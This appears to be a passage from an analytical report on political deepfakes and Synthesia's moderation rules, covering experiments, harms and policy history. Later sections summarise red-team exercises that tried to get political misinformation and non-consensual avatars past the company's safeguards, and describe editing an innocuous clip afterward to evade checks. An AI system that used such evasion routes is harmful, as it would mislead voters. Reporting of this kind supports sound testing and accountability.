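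Talarico won, and the Republicans suffered heavy losses, although about 90 per cent of the AI ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Javaid (2026) states her conclusion in her title, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, though Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The results suggest that AI ads can't rescue a party in a bad year. They can't show that the ads had no effect, because the party might have lost by more without them, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

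Better video has had a clearer effect on who uses deepfakes than on election results. In 2024, campaign staff feared a public backlash if they used AI. Two years later, national party committees were paying to broadcast AI-generated ads. Riparbelli forecast approved use, but many of the midterm ads attributed words and actions to opponents who had not consented.

### What experiments find

Experiments can test belief in deepfakes more directly than election results can, and their findings are less reassuring. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on whether people can tell deepfakes from genuine material. Average accuracy was about 56 per cent, which was not reliably better than guessing. Participants in such studies usually judge a clip without knowing who posted it, so checking the source, as Riparbelli advises, might still help.

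Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans invented political scandals as deepfake videos, audio and text. More than 40 per cent of those who saw the videos believed them, but the audio and text were about equally convincing, so the video format made little difference. This supports the claim that deepfakes belong with older forms of lying, though the older forms are also worryingly effective.

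Three experiments published in 2026 by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky fit his optimism less well. They showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression, and warned some of them beforehand that it was fake. Most participants still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including many who said they believed the warning. Each experiment had only a few hundred participants, and the researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task contributed to the result. But if the result holds up, labels and public scepticism will protect candidates less than Riparbelli expects.

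Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, describes how this could happen. A deepfake can link a person with a shameful act in viewers' minds even if they know the act never took place. But he thinks elections have so far escaped serious disruption because politics in many countries already contains so much spin and lying that one more source of falsehood makes little difference. If he is right, the lack of disruption doesn't show that voters have adapted well.

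### Trust and the abuse of candidates

Some harms would not appear in a vote count. Simon and Altay cite a small German experiment in which seeing deepfakes made people find all kinds of media less credible, even after the researchers told them that the clips were fake. Participants also became less confident that they could tell real from fake. Simon and Altay think people may respond by relying more on sources they already trust, as Riparbelli hopes they will. However, they also cite a meta-analysis covering 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. Presuming that everything is fiction would make them even more sceptical of true news.

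The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral claim during the 2024 American campaign that photographs of crowds greeting Kamala Harris were AI fakes, although thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own pictures. According to the Ash Center, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told a Harvard audience that "AI panic is itself a democracy problem" because warnings about a small number of fakes can erode trust in authentic material. This gives some support to Riparbelli's complaint about alarm.

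Sexual deepfakes of candidates are a more concrete harm. Simon and Altay, who are sceptical about nearly every other electoral danger, warn that fake nudes can humiliate women and discourage them from taking part in politics. Polls would not record a woman who decided not to stand. Cara Hunter stayed in her race and held her seat in 2022 by 14 votes. With a margin that small, a fake that changed very few votes could have unseated her.

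### Whether the larger harms lie elsewhere

The available figures support Riparbelli most clearly on sexual deepfakes. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for a 2024 paper, and 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of synthetic sexual images. In February 2026 UNICEF reported that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had said that someone turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. Both figures are self-reported, so they miss victims who never found out.

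The sexual deepfakes are not directly comparable with the 16 viral cases in Britain's election, since a single political clip can reach millions of voters. But they have very many identifiable victims, whereas researchers have yet to show that a political deepfake changed a national result. Cavedon-Taylor also contrasts the well-documented harm to women with the lack of evidence that deepfakes have disrupted elections.

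Fraud is a more mixed case. Deepfake fraud does serious harm, and individual losses can be very large, but it accounts for a small share of reported losses from internet crime. In 2019 criminals cloned a chief executive's voice and persuaded an employee of a British energy company to send them $243,000. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. The FBI's internet crime centre received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of roughly $890 million. That was about 4 per cent of the nearly $21 billion that victims reported losing to internet crime that year, and it includes uses of AI other than deepfakes.

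## Synthesia's rules on political and news content

Riparbelli wants companies to take reasonable steps against misuse, and Synthesia's main step is to screen every script before making the video. The company has changed its rules on politics and news several times since 2023. It first banned political subjects, but now restricts who may talk about them and whose face they may use.

### The rules from 2023 to 2026

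When the Wolf News clips came to light, Synthesia's terms prohibited "political, sexual, personal, criminal and discriminatory content", as Popular Science reported. Such a broad ban is hard to enforce because many ordinary business videos touch on something political or personal. Synthesia then made it more specific by stopping customers from making political content with stock avatars and limiting news-style videos to enterprise accounts, its top tier, for organisations whose identity it verifies. Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024) presents both changes as a response to Graphika's findings.

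On 4 March 2024 the company published its election measures in a post by Voica, *Preparing for the global elections cycle of 2024 and beyond*. Customers could not use stock avatars to interfere with the democratic process or to report on current events. Those with custom avatars could use them to express political opinions as long as they followed the other content policies. Voica also promised more checks on people opening the cheaper accounts. He said the trust and safety team made up 10 per cent of the company's headcount, whereas four people had been monitoring for violations a year earlier.

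In April 2024 Riparbelli said Synthesia did not allow political content, which does not match the March post. He may have been simplifying, or thinking only of stock avatars.

The rule changed again on 10 October 2024, less than four weeks before the American presidential election and after India, Britain and the European Union had already voted. In *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia*, Voica (2024) announced that customers would need both an enterprise account and a custom avatar to make political content. His main reason was accountability, because Synthesia would know which organisation was behind the message and viewers would see who was delivering it. The rule was stricter than the one in March, since custom-avatar owners on cheaper plans could no longer make political content, but looser than the blanket ban of early 2023.

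Both conditions still applied in 2026. *Disagreeable Content*, a page by Diaz-Gomes in Synthesia's help centre, lists the content that customers who meet both conditions may make, including political opinions, policy analysis, campaign material and satire. Nobody may make videos that undermine democratic processes, for example by interfering with voting. Customers may use stock avatars to describe historical political events, but not to interpret them. Reporting on current events also requires an enterprise account and a custom avatar, although enterprise customers may use stock avatars for internal news such as a new hire.

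Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy*, in the version in force in November 2026, similarly bars stock avatars from news broadcasts, political campaigns and commentary on current events, but it allows exceptions with Synthesia's written consent. Customers also need written consent to use a stock avatar in paid advertising on social media, a rule that would have covered the House of News advertisements on YouTube.

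One clause in the policy forbids customers to use a stock avatar in a way that suggests the actor personally holds a political view, but then appears to exempt enterprise customers. This may be a drafting error, since Synthesia's *Platform Integrity* guidelines forbid stock avatars from stating any opinion. It still deserves correcting, because Torres feared this kind of association.

Another change that could matter more is that custom avatars now include faces that customers design with AI (Voica, 2026, *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*). The accountability argument of October 2024 depended on a real person's consent. The written policy still refers to consent from "the individual", which suggests that political videos need a real person. If Synthesia accepted AI-designed faces for these videos, a verified organisation could address voters through a presenter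 who doesn't exist.

### What happens to a script

Synthesia calls its approach moderation at the point of creation, meaning it checks a script before generating the video instead of removing the video after people have shared it. A political script goes through several checks.

The customer first needs an enterprise account, for which Synthesia verifies the organisation or individual. The person whose face will appear then goes through the identity check for custom avatars. Synthesia also requires the customer to confirm that this person is of legal age and has given free, informed consent.

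The customer then writes the script, can get automated feedback on passages that may break a rule, and clicks "Generate". According to Farley's *Guide to Content Moderation*, automated systems screen all content and pass anything they flag to human moderators. The moderators consider the script, the video's purpose and the type of avatar, as Diaz-Gomes explains in *Understanding Synthesia's Manual Review Process*. The same script can therefore pass with one avatar and fail with another.

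If the script passes, Synthesia produces the video. If it fails, the customer receives a notice naming the policy involved. Synthesia sometimes withholds the full reasons because, according to Farley's *How does Synthesia moderate content?*, they could help people work around the rules. The customer can edit and resubmit the script. Paying customers can also appeal to a separate reviewer, and in *How do I resolve a rejected video?*, Farley promises a decision within 48 hours. Customers who keep submitting rejected material risk suspension.

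Voica (2026), in *Why we're partnering with Cinder*, reports that automated systems checked about 11.58 million items in 2025 and removed 841,957, about 7 per cent, up from about 5 per cent in 2024. Human review fell from 792,586 items in 2024 to either 382,792 or 441,086 in 2025, as Voica gives two different totals. Cinder, a company that sells moderation software, now supplies an AI agent that double-checks automated decisions and sends only the judgement calls to people.

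Customers made 12,450 appeals in 2025, and Synthesia reversed its decision in about 31 per cent of them. *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* (Voica, 2025) put the reversal rate for 2024 at 21.5 per cent. Customers presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, so the reversal rate is a poor guide to how many of the other refusals were wrong. But appeals amounted to less than 2 per cent of removals, and some customers with an equally good case probably did not appeal. These totals cover every kind of content and don't show how many political videos Synthesia refused or wrongly let through.

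Checking requests before a video is made helps in elections, where a social media platform may remove a fake only after thousands of people have seen it. But Synthesia must then "judge the request, not the finished file", according to The Next Web's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026). A customer can download an innocuous clip, add an invented broadcaster's logo in ordinary editing software and post it with a false caption. Synthesia can ban that customer later, but like a social media platform, it would be acting after the video was posted.

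### Three examples under the October 2024 rule

Synthesia should refuse to let a political party use a stock avatar to read a campaign message, however accurate the message is and whatever the party pays for its account. The stated purpose is to protect the actors, who, as Farley points out, might disagree with the opinions in the script. This is a better reason than preventing misinformation, because moderators do not have to decide whether a political claim is true. It would have been enough to stop the Alisha clip from Burkina Faso.

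If the party has a verified enterprise account and uses its leader's custom avatar with the leader's consent, Synthesia can produce the same message. It still reviews the script and should refuse one that gives a false polling date. If the party adds a stock avatar to introduce the leader, moderators may reject the entire video because, according to Farley in *Guidelines for Using Stock and Personal Avatars in Videos*, they judge each video as a whole.

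Two of the later rules make this second case less certain. The list of prohibited political tactics includes "polarizing rhetorics", and a moderator who took that literally could reject many normal campaign speeches. In April 2026 Voica wrote that Synthesia prohibits avatars depicting public figures, which seems to exclude any party leader. He was discussing faces designed with AI, so he probably meant that customers may not copy somebody else's likeness.

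In the third example, a charity wants a stock avatar to read an accurate news item about a flood. Synthesia should refuse this too, under its separate news rule, which the October change did not affect. In a similar test that summer, Synthesia rejected an accurate video about current affairs and cited its misinformation policy. It defended the refusal but conceded that its message should have explained the reason more clearly. A charity told that its accurate video had broken a misinformation policy would probably distrust the whole system.

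The charity's other options are unclear. In July 2024 GZERO Media (2024) reported that only news organisations with enterprise subscriptions could make news content. The 2026 help page requires an enterprise account and a custom avatar but does not limit reporting to news organisations. The charity could now apparently publish its item if it had both.

### Riparbelli's reasons and the cost to free expression

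Riparbelli defended the restrictions in the December 2024 interview with TED while admitting they were unusual. He said nobody expects PowerPoint to stop a user from making a slide about something horrible, or blames Microsoft when a school shooter writes a manifesto in Word. People instead hold the platform that distributes the material responsible. He still thought it right to be "overly restrictive" while the technology is new, and suggested society might take a different view in 10 or 15 years.

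The comparison with Word explains why customers find the rules strange, but Synthesia has a stronger case for having them. Instead of a blank page, it supplies a realistic person who seems to mean what he says, and its stock avatars use real actors' faces. That justifies more control than a word processor needs, at least over stock avatars. It is a weaker reason to restrict someone who wants to state his own opinion with his own face.

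Riparbelli also described a video on a divisive subject that a large newspaper had treated as propaganda. He did not identify the video. Synthesia checked it and found nothing untrue, although he accepted that the framing could push viewers towards a conclusion. Synthesia decided that such cases were too hard to manage and restricted news altogether. He called this "a shame", because NGOs and citizen journalists had been making great content on the platform.

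The TED transcript quotes Riparbelli as saying "we don't allow news and current events content on an enterprise customer", which is the reverse of the policy. Four months earlier, Synthesia had written that it blocked news-like content from non-enterprise accounts, and GZERO Media had described the rule the same way. TED warns that its transcripts may not match the audio, so he probably said or meant that only enterprise customers could make news content.

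His regret is reasonable, because the rule sorts customers by what they can afford as well as by trustworthiness. When GZERO Media tested the product, ordinary plans cost $22 or $67 a month and enterprise customers negotiated a price. A citizen journalist on an ordinary plan cannot use Synthesia to report the news, even if she has proved her identity and made an avatar of herself. A government ministry with a propaganda budget could easily meet both conditions, and then only the content rules could stop it. Synthesia could reduce this unfairness by offering small groups the enterprise identity check without the rest of the enterprise package.

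Synthesia doesn't regard itself as a forum for debate. Voica told GZERO Media, "We're not a marketplace of ideas," and the company told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that it did not share the Silicon Valley view of internet platforms as a "public town square". A refusal by Synthesia doesn't silence the citizen journalist, who can still film herself with a phone. She loses most if she relied on an avatar to hide her face from a hostile government, and the October rule leaves her no safe way to do that on Synthesia.

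Sam Gregory, who heads WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, considers Synthesia's terms stricter than he might want but possibly sensible. His view carries some weight because WITNESS works with the sort of people the rules exclude. But he has some connection to Synthesia, which has taken part in a WITNESS project that analyses suspected deepfakes.

Riparbelli acknowledged that strict rules may slow Synthesia's growth, but they also appeal to the customers it most wants, banks and other large companies that don't want to share a supplier with propagandists. By April 2026 the company was becoming somewhat less strict. Voica admitted that the early automated safeguards had blocked legitimate videos, and said that Synthesia now aimed to make fewer such mistakes.

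### Outside tests

In the summer of 2024 Synthesia hired Risky Business Solutions, a threat intelligence firm, to try to break its rules. Two experts, a former analyst at America's National Security Agency and a veteran of US Air Force influence operations, spent a month on the work. They tried to make subtle material such as polarising, news-like videos and promotions for dubious cryptocurrencies. Synthesia says it blocked all of these but produced one video containing misinformation about COVID-19. Further tests in that area found no more failures.

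Synthesia deserves some credit for disclosing this failure itself, but it did not say how many videos the testers tried to make, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

A larger exercise followed in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, ran it with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Martin Tschammer, Synthesia's head of security, reported the results on the company's website. Thirty testers made more than 40 attempts to create avatars, some of them of celebrities and politicians, and Synthesia blocked every attempt that lacked consent. The testers also submitted more than 75 scripts meant to violate six policies, including the one on political content. Only one script, which contained a confusing medical claim about sunlight and cancer, got through.

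The result is encouraging for political content, but the sample is small. Tschammer does not break it down by policy. If the scripts were spread evenly across policies, about a dozen were political, and a system that misses one political script in ten would still have a 28 per cent chance of catching all twelve.

NIST has not released its own findings, which would be a useful check. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that testers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of the systems tested, which also included Meta's Llama language model. It isn't clear how many of the 139, if any, concerned Synthesia. One participant recalled in a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, that the group worked to exploit four systems, including video avatars, and added, "And boy howdy, did we". That sounds less tidy than Tschammer's account, though the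 remark covers all four systems and gives no details.

RTBF, the Belgian public broadcaster, ran a more recent test for a 2026 documentary about AI scams. According to Voica, Synthesia refused to make political propaganda, non-consensual deepfakes, racist content and cryptocurrency scams, while several competitors made all of them. Journalists chose these tests, so they are more independent than an exercise the company commissioned, but this summary of the results still comes from Synthesia. If that summary is accurate, the rules probably keep many propagandists off Synthesia and send some of them to its competitors, which protects the company's actors more than it protects voters.

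### Avatars that answer in real time

All these checks work best on a finished script. On 15 July 2026 Synthesia launched a service that lets enterprise customers put a live, talking avatar on their own websites, where its words are generated only after a visitor asks a question. Synthesia's *Interactive Avatar API* describes an open system in which customers can supply their own language model and their own speech recognition and speech synthesis software, while Synthesia renders the avatar.

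Some existing protections still apply. Synthesia can verify the customer, require consent for the avatar and terminate an account that breaks the rules. An anonymous operation like Wolf News would struggle to get an enterprise account.

Checking the words is harder. Software could screen each sentence before the avatar speaks it, but this would add a short delay. If the customer's system supplied finished audio instead of text, Synthesia would first have to transcribe it. The company relies on human moderators to judge ambiguous political material, and they could not review an answer that a visitor expects within a second or two. A single sentence may also look harmless even when the conversation as a whole is leading a voter to a false conclusion.

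Synthesia could test a customer's system before launch by asking it hundreds of political questions. But the customer might change the language model the next day, or a visitor might coax the system into an untested answer. Regular audits of recorded conversations would catch some of these problems, but only after someone had heard the answer. So for live avatars, Synthesia would need to combine its checks at the point of creation with the after-the-fact moderation it set out to replace.

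Commercial pressure may favor looser rules. Riparbelli told TED that people want lifelike computers, and that he expected the restrictions that make chatbots avoid giving opinions to disappear over time. He was speaking about the industry in general and said that Synthesia would keep its focus on business. Still, an avatar that shares its opinions freely would be hard to reconcile with a rule that only identified people may express political opinions.
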